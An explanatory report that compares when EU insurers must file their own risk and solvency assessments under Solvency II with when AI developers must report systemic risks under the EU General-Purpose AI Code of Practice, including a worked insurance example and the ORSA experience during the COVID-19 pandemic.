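# When insurers and AI developers must report their risks: annual and trigger-based cycles in the ORSA and the EU Code of Practice

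## The two kinds of risk report and the rules that time them

Insurers in the European Union must regularly assess their own risks, work out how much capital those risks call for, and give the results to their supervisor. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most capable AI models in the EU have similarly had to assess whether their models could cause large-scale harm and reduce that risk, and most of them have agreed to send the European Commission written reports about it. Both sets of rules cover what a company reports and when. Timing matters because a risk assessment goes out of date as the risks change, and the supervisor has only the old one to work from until the next arrives.

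### What an insurer reports

The insurer's report is the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), part of Solvency II, the EU's regime for how insurers manage risk and how much capital they hold. Every insurer and reinsurer in the regime performs its own ORSA and sends the results to its national supervisor. Solvency II does not cover some of the smallest insurers.

Article 45 of the Solvency II Directive governs the ORSA. Its text is available on the page *Own risk and solvency assessment* from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU body that issues guidelines to national supervisors and insurers. The article requires an insurer to do at least three things. It must estimate its overall solvency needs, given its business strategy, its approved limits for risk-taking, and its risk profile (the risks it faces and their size). It must check that it continuously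 meets the legal capital requirements and holds enough money to pay future claims. It must also judge how far its risk profile departs from the assumptions behind the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), the capital an insurer must hold to survive all but the worst year in 200.

That last comparison explains why the ORSA exists alongside the SCR. Many insurers calculate the SCR with a standard formula, whose assumptions may not fit a particular company. An insurer with most of its customers in one river valley, for example, could meet the SCR and still have good reason to hold more capital. It uses the ORSA to assess whether it does. The company must take the result into account in its strategic decisions, although the result does not itself set a legal capital requirement.

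The assessment can also cover risks that the SCR handles badly. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025), which revises Solvency II, gives climate change as an example because it is hard to quantify and may unfold over a longer period than the SCR covers.

### What an AI developer reports

On the AI side, developers report risks in two documents. Both come from the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drafted for the Commission. A developer that commits to follow the Code is a signatory. The chapter covers "systemic" risks from the most advanced models. Every signatory must examine four of these risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation of people.

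The Safety and Security Framework ("Framework") covers the whole company. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes it as the overarching document that explains how the developer manages risk. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the Framework defines tiers of risk, the level of risk the company will accept, and who is responsible for what. It also fixes the points at which the company will run extra, lighter tests on a model, such as after a set time or amount of training. For each risk with defined tiers, it includes the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far.

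The Model Report covers one model. It contains the test results, a description of the safeguards, and the developer's argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. A developer with three models of this class would therefore normally have one Framework and three Model Reports. The Framework may also set the timing of the reports. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, includes a section on Model Report updates in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer.

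Both documents go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. As CSET points out, signatories have to publish summaries only under limited conditions, so outsiders often won't be able to check whether a report was on time.

The ORSA has no exact counterpart among these documents. Like the Framework, it covers a whole company, but it consists of findings about present risks, so its content is closer to that of a Model Report. Insurers keep the procedures in a separate document, the ORSA policy, where the board sets how often the assessment takes place and what would prompt an extra one. Comparing a yearly ORSA with a yearly review of the Framework therefore means comparing an assessment of risks with a review of procedures.

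### The law behind each report

Three layers of rules govern the ORSA. The top layer is the Solvency II Directive (2009/138/EC), which each member state has to write into its own law. Better Regulation's *Regulation 47 Own risk and solvency assessment* shows one such national rule, which follows Article 45 of the directive almost word for word. The second layer is the Commission's Delegated Regulation 2015/35, which adds detail and applies directly across the EU. The lowest layer consists of guidelines. EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* cites Article 45 of the directive and Articles 262 and 306 of the delegated regulation as its basis.

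Guidelines rank below legislation, but they affect what supervisors in different countries expect. EIOPA (2026) proposed in April to shorten 13 sets of guidelines, including the ORSA set. *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) puts the cut at around 83 of 294 individual guidelines. EIOPA argued partly that supervisors already follow the guidance it proposed to delete as a matter of course. The Actuarial Association of Europe replied in *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) that supervisors may do so because the guidance exists. It also argued that guidelines keep national practice consistent and settle technical points that the two upper layers leave open. Its detailed objections concerned other sets, such as those on internal models and own funds, and it raised no specific complaint about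 the ORSA cuts.

AI developers face fewer layers of rules than insurers because the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly without national legislation. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). CSET considers the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out these duties, and the Code supplies the missing detail. All the relevant reporting intervals, such as six months, 12 months and five business days, come from the Code.

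The two regimes differ in how firmly their timing rules bind. The Solvency II directive requires insurers to reassess their risks after a significant change, and no insurer it covers can opt out. The matching duty for AI developers is in the Code of Practice, which they may decline to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it can propose other means of doing so, presumably with other intervals. Signatories get lighter paperwork and more legal certainty. CSET describes a "presumption of conformity" for signatories, but under the Code's own text, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

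Most of the major companies have signed the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the reporting rules. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list. Many of the 21 are smaller firms whose models probably fall below the threshold for this chapter. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk obligations, but warn that the computing threshold could soon cover far more.

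### When the rules took effect

Solvency II has applied since January 2016, so insurers and supervisors have had nearly eleven years with the ORSA. The existing rules apply until 30 January 2027, when the revised directive and the Commission's matching amendments to the delegated regulation take effect. The shortened guidelines are to start on the same day.

The AI rules are much newer. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not enforce them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and discussing with them how to improve their assessments. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information and access to models, require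 safeguards, impose fines, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Providers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus has postponed other parts of the AI Act. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the delays apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as hiring and exam scoring. They do not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models. As of December 2026, the AI reporting rules have been in use for sixteen months and under enforcement for the last four.

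### Four ways to time a report

A rule can require a report at set intervals, when something changes, when the company plans a certain action, or within a set time after the work ends. Both regimes use a mix of these.

The simplest timing rule is a set period. Under the EU Code of Practice, signatories must reassess their Framework at least every 12 months, counting from the release of a model. ("Release" here means what the law calls placing on the market, first making a model available in the EU.) A scheduled report falls due whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, and a supervisor can easily see when it is late. But if a risk changes at a random point in a 12-month cycle, the next assessment is on average six months away, and at worst almost a year. A six-month cycle halves both delays but requires twice as many assessments.

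Article 45 also sets a trigger-based rule for insurers, who must perform a new ORSA "without any delay" after any significant change in their risk profile. A triggered report can follow an event much faster than a scheduled one, but someone must first notice the change and judge it significant. In both regimes, that person usually works for the company that will have to do the extra work. Under the Code, whether a signatory must update its Model Report depends on what it has "reasonable grounds to believe".

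A third type of rule requires a company to complete an assessment before it can act. For example, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it releases a model. This gives the company a reason to finish promptly, and the assessment comes before the public is exposed to the risk. But such a rule works only when there is an action to delay. It doesn't help when users discover a dangerous new way to use a model already on the market, or when an insurer's investments collapse overnight, because the company isn't taking an action that the rule could delay.

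Finally, a rule can set a deadline for handing over finished work. A signatory must give the AI Office access to an updated Framework within five business days of confirming it. Because the five days start at confirmation, this deadline does not limit how long the analysis may take.

The reporting lag is the time between a change in risk and the report that takes account of it. It consists of the wait before a new assessment starts, the time the assessment takes, and the time it takes to deliver the result. Periods and triggers shorten the wait, and delivery deadlines shorten the last step. The assessment itself has the loosest limits. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to complete Model Report updates within "a reasonable amount of time", and Article 45 gives no number of days either. Only the duty to assess before release can bring the lag to zero, and only for changes the developer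 makes itself.

Several rules combine a fixed schedule with triggers. Signatories reassess the Framework after 12 months or when they have reason to think it has become inadequate, whichever comes first. In their statement, the drafters also recommended reviewing the Code itself regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

How well any such combination works depends on how fast the risk changes. An insurer's policies and investments usually change slowly enough for a yearly assessment to stay fairly accurate for most of the year, though the COVID-19 pandemic was a severe exception. AI models can change much faster. In July 2025 the Code's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. A released model can also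 gain capabilities through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. The questions are which mix of periods, triggers, conditions and deadlines keeps the reporting lag short when capabilities can jump within months, and how much of insurers' experience with a yearly report and an extra one after a shock applies to AI.

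## The annual ORSA and what is reported between ORSAs

Since 2016, a guideline has set the yearly interval for the ORSA, because the directive does not specify one. The original Article 45(5), available from EIOPA, requires only that insurers perform scheduled assessments "regularly". Under Guideline 14 in EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015), insurers should perform the ORSA at least annually. National supervisors did not have to adopt the guideline, but each had two months to confirm that it would comply or give EIOPA its reasons for not complying.

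Directive (EU) 2025/2 writes the interval into law. From 30 January 2027, Article 45(5) will require insurers to perform an ORSA annually, and they must still reassess without delay after a significant change. Most insurers will notice little difference, since they already perform an ORSA every year. The larger practical change is a new exception that lets some insurers perform one every two years.

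### Who may wait two years

Small and non-complex insurers may perform the ORSA every two years, as may certain captives (insurers that cover only the risks of the industrial or commercial group they belong to). The supervisor can require a shorter interval if an insurer's circumstances call for one. The trigger rule still applies, so an insurer on the two-year cycle must perform an extra ORSA after a significant change.

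To count as small and non-complex, an insurer must meet a list of criteria for two financial years in a row. A non-life insurer, for example, may collect no more than €100 million a year in premiums, and its premiums must have exceeded its claims and costs on average over the last three years. A life insurer may hold no more than €1 billion in technical provisions, the money set aside for future claims. Both must meet the SCR. An insurer that calculates its SCR with its own internal model never qualifies. Captives can use the two-year cycle without meeting these size limits if they insure almost nobody outside the group's own companies and sell no compulsory liability insurance.

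EIOPA was stricter when it wrote the guidelines. Respondents to its 2014 consultation worried that the ORSA would overburden small and medium-sized insurers. EIOPA replied that every insurer needs to understand its risks and how much capital it needs to cover them. It let smaller companies use simpler methods but still required them to carry out the ORSA every year.

To qualify for the new exception, an insurer must declare that it plans no strategic change within the next three years that would make it fail the classification criteria. Other insurers can also apply for the two-year cycle, but they need the supervisor's prior approval and must declare that they plan no strategic change affecting their risk profile over the same period. The supervisor may withdraw that approval at any time if the risk profile changes. An insurer therefore gets the longer interval partly because it expects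 its risks to stay much the same. A developer of the most capable AI models would struggle to make such a declaration, because it usually plans to build a stronger model.

The classification changes slowly when the forecast turns out wrong. An insurer that stops meeting the criteria must tell its supervisor without delay, but it loses the status only if the failure persists for two consecutive years, and the loss takes effect from the following financial year. For example, a small insurer whose premiums rise above €100 million in 2028 and stay there could remain on the two-year cycle until the end of 2029 unless the supervisor stepped in. The supervisor can do so if the insurer breaches the SCR or risks breaching it within three months, if its governance is ineffective, or if material changes in its risks could take it well outside the criteria.

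### One cycle, from reference date to report

EIOPA's *Q&A 1350* answers a question received in December 2018 about an insurer that planned to deliver its ORSA report for 2016 in July 2017, more than a year after its report for 2015. It explains how the dates in a normal cycle relate to each other.

The insurer chooses when to perform the regular ORSA and states the timing in its ORSA policy. The assessment starts from the insurer's figures on one particular day, called the reference date. Insurers would normally use the same day for the SCR. EIOPA accepts a different date if the insurer's risk profile has not changed materially between the two.

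For example, an insurer whose financial year ends on 31 December calculates its SCR as of 31 December 2025 and uses the same figures for the ORSA it performs during 2026. EIOPA normally expects the board to sign off the 2026 ORSA by the end of December 2026. Under Article 312 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014), the insurer has two weeks from concluding the assessment to send its report, so the supervisor receives it by mid-January 2027 at the latest. The July delivery in the question would have been about six months late. EIOPA added that a gap of more than a year between two reports would normally be inconsistent with Guideline 14.

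An insurer may finish much earlier than these limits, but one that uses all the time available delivers a report whose starting figures are already a year old. The supervisor relies on that report until the next one arrives in mid-January 2028, when the figures are just over two years old. On a two-year cycle, the figures could be three years old by the time the next report arrives.

The greatest age a supervisor's figures can reach is the time from the reference date to delivery plus the interval between reports. An insurer that reports annually, six months after the reference date, therefore never leaves its supervisor with figures more than 18 months old. That is about six months less than the slowest permitted timetable allows, and it requires no extra ORSAs. Reporting every six months but still taking a year over each report would bring the same improvement with twice as many reports.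 Anyone designing a reporting cycle for AI developers has the same choice between asking for more frequent reports and asking for fresher ones.

Old starting figures matter less than they may seem to, because the assessment projects the company's position forward from them. The insurer must also perform a new ORSA if something significant happens in the meantime. The figures should therefore be as much as two years old only when nothing significant has changed, although the insurer usually decides whether that is the case.

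The revised directive does not change the two-week deadline. It sets time limits for other information that insurers send to supervisors, but none specifically for the ORSA report, so the delegated regulation still sets that deadline. Any change would have to come from the Commission's amending regulation, (EU) 2026/269.

### Why a year seemed enough

Guideline 14 does not explain why the ORSA should be annual, but the rules around it suggest several reasons. One is that insurers must calculate the SCR at least once a year, and part of the ORSA compares the company's actual risks with the assumptions behind that figure. It makes sense to repeat the comparison when the SCR is recalculated.

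Business planning is another reason for an annual ORSA. Article 45(4) makes the ORSA an integral part of business strategy, and under Guideline 13 the insurer should use the results to manage its capital, plan its business and design its products. Companies commonly revise their plans and budgets once a year. An ORSA on the same schedule can influence the plan before the board approves it, while the results of one completed between planning rounds may not be used until the next round.

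The most important reason is probably that the ORSA looks several years ahead. EIOPA asks insurers to take a medium-term or long-term view of their capital needs, as appropriate. They should also consider possible material changes in their risk profile, and the amount and quality of their capital over the whole business planning period. If a company projects three years ahead and the business develops roughly as projected, its report is still useful a year later. The report goes out of date when something happens that the projection didn't include. The case for a yearly cycle therefore depends on how well the company can forecast its own risks.

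EIOPA recognised that a yearly ORSA does not suit every insurer. Under Guideline 4, an insurer's ORSA policy, which it reviews yearly, must justify the interval between assessments. The justification should take particular account of the insurer's risks and of how much its capital needs fluctuate compared with the capital it holds. For example, suppose two insurers each need €100 million of capital. The first holds €200 million, and its needs rarely move by more than €10 million in a year. The second holds €110 million, and its needs can move by €20 million in a year. The second insurer could run short of capital before its next yearly ORSA, so it has much more reason to assess itself every six months or every quarter.

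Guideline 4 makes the interval depend on how quickly a company's needs could use up its safety margin, which is a better guide for AI than the yearly interval itself. A regulator could similarly ask how quickly a model's capabilities could outgrow what its safeguards can handle. But insurers measure the margin and its changes in euros, while AI developers have no common unit for either.

The revised directive also allows for risks that change slowly. Under the new Article 45a, each insurer must assess whether climate change exposes it to material risk. If it does, the insurer must specify at least two long-term scenarios, one with global warming below 2°C and one with warming significantly above that. It must analyse their effect on its business at regular intervals of no more than three years, and review the scenarios at least as often. Small and non-complex insurers don't have to produce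 the scenarios. A yearly ORSA may therefore include a fresh view of interest rates beside a climate analysis that is almost three years old. This seems sensible for a risk that unfolds over decades. The same method could also be used to update the fastest-changing part of a report often and the rest less often.

From 2027, supervisors will be able to ask selected insurers to consider risks to the financial system as a whole, such as many companies holding the same investments. Supervisors will then combine the results and tell insurers what to consider in future ORSAs. A common yearly cycle also helps with this, because results are easier to combine when insurers assess themselves at about the same time.

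### The proposal to shorten the guidelines

In April 2026, EIOPA proposed shorter guidelines that could affect both Guideline 4 and Guideline 14. It wanted to cut the length of its Solvency II guidelines by at least 25% where possible, and had already shortened nine other sets, mostly by more than that. The exercise is only about shortening. EIOPA considered proposals for new or amended guidelines but found no major gap that needed immediate attention, so the exercise is unlikely to bring tighter timing rules.

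EIOPA's two main reasons for deleting a guideline were that the practice is already established and that the revised law already covers the point. In its response to the consultation, Insurance Europe (2026), the federation of national insurers' associations, accepted deleting guidelines that duplicate the law, but pointed out that this would not reduce anyone's workload because the legal duty remains. It was more cautious about deletions based on established practice, since guidance on well-known processes still helps smaller insurers and companies new to the market.

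Guideline 14 almost exactly duplicates Article 45(5), which already specifies "annually", so deleting it would not change when insurers report. The guideline may even mislead, since its wording leaves no room for the two-year exception.

Guideline 4 goes further than Article 45, which does not require insurers to justify the chosen interval by the volatility of their capital needs or to list in advance the events that would prompt an extra ORSA. If EIOPA removed those points, and neither the delegated regulation nor another guideline included them, insurers would probably keep their existing policies for a while. But the Actuarial Association of Europe warned, about the guidelines in general, that established practice can erode as supervisory staff change and institutional memory fades. In this case, an insurer could come to default to an annual ORSA without asking whether that interval suited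 the company. Insurance Europe's only comment on the ORSA guidelines was that the shorter version should stay clear about the assessment's role in strategic decisions and risk management.

Comments on EIOPA's *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) closed on 8 July 2026. The consultation page then listed the consultation paper but no final guidelines. A week later EIOPA published a different package, on matters such as liquidity and the calculation of the risk margin. According to Gazeta Ubezpieczeniowa's *EIOPA przedstawiła wytyczne i standardy techniczne w ramach przeglądu dyrektywy Wypłacalność II* (2026), this package completed the legal instruments that the Solvency II review required EIOPA to write. The existing ORSA guidelines continue to apply until EIOPA replaces them.

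### What supervisors receive in between

Supervisors can learn before the next ORSA that an insurer is in trouble. Insurers also send them regular figures, and Articles 102 and 138 of the existing directive require insurers to report certain changes at once. EIOPA publishes the texts on its pages *Frequency of calculation* (Article 102) and *Non-Compliance with the Solvency Capital Requirement* (Article 138).

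| What the insurer sends | What makes it due | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly figures | End of each quarter | 5 weeks |
| Annual figures | End of the financial year | 14 weeks, rising to 16 in January 2027 |
| Narrative report on the business and its risks | End of the financial year, normally every third year | 14 weeks, rising to 18 in January 2027 |
| Recalculated SCR | Risk profile departs significantly from the assumptions behind the last SCR | "Without delay" |
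| Notice of a capital shortfall | Insurer sees a breach of the SCR, or a risk of one within three months | Immediately |
| Recovery plan | Insurer sees a breach of the SCR | 2 months |

The quarterly figures do the most to keep the supervisor up to date. Just before the next set is due, the latest figures describe the company as it stood about four months earlier, compared with up to two years for an ORSA. The revised directive keeps the five-week limit for quarterly figures but gives insurers longer to prepare the annual figures and the narrative report. It also lets the Commission extend reporting deadlines in health emergencies, natural catastrophes and other extreme events. Such extensions are understandable, but they may delay information when risks are changing fastest.

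Supervisors may excuse insurers from quarterly reporting if it would be overly burdensome, as long as the excused insurers still report once a year and together make up no more than 20% of the national market. Small and non-complex insurers have priority for this relief, and some captives get it automatically. These same insurers can do the ORSA every two years, so for some of them the supervisor may have only annual figures between assessments.

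Article 102 requires an insurer to monitor its available capital and its solvency capital requirement (SCR) on an ongoing basis, and to recalculate the SCR without delay if its risks depart significantly from the assumptions behind the last reported figure. The supervisor may also order a recalculation if evidence suggests that the insurer's risk profile has changed significantly. This power reduces the reliance on the insurer's own judgement, although much of the supervisor's evidence comes from the insurer's regular figures. Article 45 does not include a similar power for the ORSA.

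Article 138 has the clearest trigger. It depends on whether an insurer has enough capital to cover the SCR, which leaves little room to argue about whether a change was significant. The insurer must also notify its supervisor as soon as it sees a risk of a breach in the next three months. Article 139 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) contains the same duty for the Minimum Capital Requirement, a second capital threshold.

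An insurer that breaches the SCR normally has six months to restore its capital or reduce its risks, and the supervisor may add three more. If EIOPA declares an exceptional adverse situation, such as a sharp and unforeseen fall in financial markets, the supervisor can extend the period by up to seven years. The insurer must then send a progress report every three months, while the yearly cycle stays the same for other insurers.

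All these reports track the company's capital, so they work best for risks that quickly affect its accounts. If flooding becomes more likely in the river valley from the earlier example, the insurer's investments and past claims stay the same, and the standard formula may produce much the same SCR as before, even though most of its customers live there. The quarterly figures could look healthy until the first large flood. To find the higher risk before then, someone at the company has to reassess the valley, which means performing a new ORSA.

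## The non-regular ORSA and its test in the pandemic

A non-regular ORSA, also called an ad hoc ORSA, is one that an insurer performs outside its normal schedule after a significant change in its risk profile. It is the only part of the ORSA rules designed for sudden change, so its record matters more than the yearly cycle's for deciding when AI developers should report. In 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic gave almost all insurers reason to ask, at about the same time, whether they had to perform one.

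### What counts as a significant change

Neither Article 45 nor the guidelines set a numerical threshold for "significant". EIOPA's explanatory text to the guidelines gives examples: starting a new line of business, major changes to approved risk limits or to reinsurance (the cover insurers buy for themselves), changes to the internal model, portfolio transfers, and major changes to the asset mix.

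Most of these changes are internal decisions, such as starting to sell pet insurance or rewriting the capital model, although EIOPA introduces them as changes that may follow from internal decisions or external factors. Two can also have external causes. Reinsurance can change because a reinsurer fails or leaves the market, and the mix of assets can shift because share prices collapse while bonds hold their value. The list includes no epidemic, flood, court ruling or financial crisis.

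Internal decisions are the easier case because the company knows the date in advance, the board minutes record what it decided, and a supervisor can later ask why no ORSA followed. With an outside event, the insurer has to notice it and then work out how much it matters to its own business. EIOPA advises insurers to use their experience from stress tests and scenario analyses to judge whether a change in external factors could significantly affect their risk profile. An insurer that has already estimated how a 25% fall in share prices would affect its capital can use that as a rough guide when prices actually fall.

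The insurer makes this judgement itself, limited mainly by the triggers listed in its ORSA policy. If the policy says that a capital ratio below 150% calls for a new assessment, the board will find it hard to justify skipping one when the ratio falls to 140%. But Guideline 4 doesn't specify how precise the triggers must be, and a policy that only repeated the words "significant change in the risk profile" would barely limit the insurer's discretion.

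Gibraltar, a British overseas territory with its own insurance supervisor, goes a little further. Under the Gibraltar Financial Services Commission's *Guidance Note on Solvency 2* (2025), the ORSA policy should be detailed rather than generic and include the triggers for an ad hoc ORSA, and the board should approve it at least once a year. If the policy omits the triggers, the ORSA report should include them. A supervisor who has the list of triggers can compare it with later events.

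US states have their own ORSA laws, and the one in Massachusetts has a very similar trigger. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *ORSA requirements*, an insurer or its group must perform an ORSA annually and "at any time when there are significant changes to the risk profile". The section doesn't include the EU's "without any delay" or define "significant". As in the EU, lawmakers left each company to work out the threshold.

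### From the trigger to the report

The guidelines do not specify how often an insurer should check whether it has met one of its triggers. A company that checks its capital ratio once a quarter could miss a fall for almost three months, however well its policy defines the threshold. Some insurers in Gibraltar keep what the supervisor there calls an "ORSA dashboard", a set of charts and key figures that follows the structure of the ORSA report but uses current data. The board can use it to revisit its assessment between reports. The supervisor encourages the practice mainly to make the ORSA part of everyday management, but a dashboard should also help insurers notice changes sooner.

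Once the insurer decides that the change is significant, it has to choose how much of the assessment to redo. EIOPA's *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021) accepts a partial ORSA that concentrates on specific areas of the risk profile, such as whether the company still complies with the SCR. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, set out two minimum requirements for such assessments in its August 2020 journal (BaFin, 2020). The insurer must cover at least the areas that contributed materially to the change. It must also show, supported by suitable stress tests, how it will keep meeting its capital requirements and holding enough for future claims under the new conditions.

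The scope of an ORSA greatly affects the reporting lag, because the easiest way to finish sooner is to assess less. But a narrow assessment can miss effects in the areas it leaves out. For instance, an insurer that reassesses only its investments after a market crash won't find out that worried customers are about to cancel their policies.

The board's involvement can also add time. The board should normally steer the ORSA and challenge the results, and it approves them before the insurer shares them with staff. The Actuarial Association of Europe asked for more flexibility in its reply to EIOPA's consultation, *Consultation paper on the Supervisory Statement on ORSA* (2021), because a board may not be able to direct a hurried assessment as it would a scheduled one. EIOPA's final statement does not include this flexibility.

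Regular and non-regular ORSAs have the same documentation requirements. The insurer needs a record of the assessment, an internal report and a report for the supervisor, although the internal report can also serve as the supervisor's report if it is detailed enough. The two-week delivery deadline applies to non-regular ORSAs too. A group that combines its companies' assessments in a single ORSA document must send any non-regular version to all the supervisors concerned.

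BaFin expects a report even when an insurer starts a non-regular ORSA and then finds that the change was smaller than it feared. If the insurer abandons the assessment partway, it must promptly submit its results so far, along with its assumptions and methods. This stops insurers from quietly dropping an assessment that has begun to look bad. It may also make a cautious insurer slower to start one, because even a false alarm must be reported.

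### An invented example

In this invented example, an insurer has an SCR of €100 million and capital of €180 million, a ratio of 180%. Its board approves the annual ORSA on 30 June 2026, using figures from 31 December 2025. The ORSA policy requires a non-regular ORSA if the ratio falls below 150%. In one stress test in the annual report, a 25% fall in share prices combined with downgrades of the corporate bonds the insurer holds lowers the ratio to an estimated 146%.

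In August, share prices fall by 30% and rating agencies downgrade many of the bonds. The insurer can tell at once that it has probably crossed its trigger, because a milder shock crossed it in the stress test. By 31 August, two months after the annual ORSA, it has confirmed that its capital is down to €154 million and that the riskier bonds have raised its SCR to €110 million, which gives a ratio of 140%.

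The company still has €44 million more than the law requires, so it has no breach to report, and it need not warn the supervisor unless it sees a risk of one within three months. But its own policy requires a new ORSA. The company limits this ORSA to its investments and its compliance with the SCR, finishes in six weeks, and sends the report by 26 October, eight weeks after it confirmed the fall. If it had waited for the next annual ORSA and kept to the same timetable, the report could have arrived as late as 14 July 2027, more than ten months after the fall.

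The supervisor would have learned of the lost capital anyway from the quarterly figures due in early November, but the non-regular ORSA also projects what could happen next. Suppose the company finds that a second shock of the same size would remove another €26 million of capital and add another €10 million to the SCR. It would then have €128 million against a requirement of €120 million, a ratio of 107%. A supervisor who saw only the 140% ratio might reasonably have left the company alone. With the projection, the supervisor and the board can discuss cutting the dividend or selling some of the riskier bonds while there is still time.

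The result depends heavily on where the board set the trigger. If it had been set at 130%, the policy would not have required a non-regular ORSA. A trigger based on the capital ratio also would not respond to a rise in flood risk like the one in the river valley. To cover that, the policy would need a second trigger that doesn't depend on capital, such as a revision of the official flood map.

### Decisions the board can assess in advance

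Under paragraph 2.60 of EIOPA's explanatory text, an insurer must also consider any major decision through the ORSA before making it, if the decision may materially affect its risks or capital. The insurer need not carry out a full ORSA and can instead work out how the decision would change the results of its last one.

For example, the invented insurer might have considered selling cyber insurance before the crash. If the new business added €25 million to the SCR, the launch alone would lower the ratio from 180% to 144%, below the company's trigger. The board would learn this while it could still start smaller or raise capital first.

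The same event can call for both this check and a non-regular ORSA. The check is an estimate that informs a decision, and EIOPA mentions no separate report on it to the supervisor. A non-regular ORSA is a new assessment, with a report, made after the risk profile has changed. EIOPA gives a new line of business as an example of a significant change, so the insurer would estimate the effect before the launch and perform a non-regular ORSA afterwards. BaFin allows an exception, set out for the pandemic, where a regular ORSA already takes account of the new findings. A company that plans its launches around its yearly ORSA may therefore need few non-regular ones.

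There is some evidence that insurers neglected the advance check, or at least didn't document it. BaFin's *ORSA Reports* (2017), a review of the first reports under Solvency II, found little information on which strategic decisions insurers had examined in the ORSA before taking them, and BaFin asked for more detail in future. Without that detail, a supervisor can't tell whether the board used the ORSA to make a decision or only described the decision afterwards.

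### How supervisors used the rule in the pandemic

The first large test of the non-regular ORSA came in March 2020, when lockdowns spread across Europe and markets fell sharply. It should have been easy to recognise, since every insurer and supervisor knew that something had happened. The only open question was how much it had changed each company's risks.

BaFin told German insurers to check whether the pandemic had materially changed their risk profile, for instance because their earlier assessment of market or underwriting risks had turned out to be inadequate. If it had, they had to perform a non-regular ORSA unless a regular one had already covered the new findings. Waiting for the regular ORSA could have meant relying on outdated figures. In 2017 BaFin had complained that many insurers performed the ORSA in the second half of the year with data from the previous year's accounts. An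 insurer that still did so in 2020 would have started its autumn ORSA with figures from December 2019, before the pandemic reached Europe, and would have had to update them for the report to be of much use.

By early August 2020, BaFin had reviewed the first non-regular ORSAs related to the pandemic. The insurers had allowed for the new market conditions when they valued their current solvency, but some had not yet analysed how they would cope in future, including how COVID-19 might affect their sales and claims. Those insurers had reacted faster than the yearly cycle required, which is the rule's purpose. But they had mainly updated the kind of figures supervisors already get every quarter and had left out the forecast, which is the most useful part of an ORSA.

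In the same issue of its journal, BaFin extended earlier exemptions from parts of insurers' reporting during the year. It kept the right to withdraw an insurer's exemption if the pandemic had hit that company. BaFin would have relied more on non-regular ORSAs for news about exempt insurers than about the rest.

Other national supervisors took different approaches. The Actuarial Association of Europe reported that the Belgian supervisor asked all insurers to perform a specific ORSA before the end of 2020, with scenarios that covered solvency, liquidity and the company's ability to keep operating. This made it unnecessary to decide whether the change was significant for each company. France instead gave insurers more time to submit the ORSA report, partly to let them show the consequences of the pandemic. The French approach probably produced better-informed reports, but the supervisor received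 them later than usual in the year when it most needed them.

A survey by the Actuarial Association of Europe (2021) suggests that most supervisors relied on closer contact with insurers. Their most common measures were to pass on EIOPA's recommendations and follow the national market closely. Some also asked for additional information on stress tests and on the money set aside for claims. A supervisor can send such a request within days of an event, without waiting for an insurer to decide that its risk profile has changed.

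### EIOPA's statement and the objections to it

EIOPA moved more slowly than the national supervisors, opening a consultation on 23 December 2020, nine months after the first lockdowns. In the announcement, EIOPA (2020) said that the situation "calls for" a non-regular ORSA where the pandemic materially affected an insurer's risk profile, particularly if the insurer had not been able to account for the impact in its regular ORSA. Comments closed on 15 March 2021, and EIOPA published the final statement on 19 July.

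The final text is weaker than the draft on the point that matters most for timing.

| Subject | Draft, December 2020 | Final statement, July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the pandemic calls for a non-regular ORSA | It should trigger one if it materially affects the risk profile | The insurer assesses on an ongoing basis whether it needs one |
| When to submit it | Earlier than the regular ORSA, if needed | No mention |
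| What kind of risk the pandemic is | A new risk | An effect on existing risks, perhaps with additional ones |
| When to plan measures to protect solvency | When the ratio comes under pressure or falls below the insurer's own limits | In similar cases, and also when the insurer may breach the SCR within three months |

The final statement's examples of material changes fit an outside shock better than the 2015 list does. They include downgrades and defaults among an insurer's investments, material changes in underwriting results in the types of insurance the pandemic affected most, and major changes to business models, products or plans. An insurer may discuss with its supervisor whether it needs a non-regular ORSA, but the insurer makes the decision.

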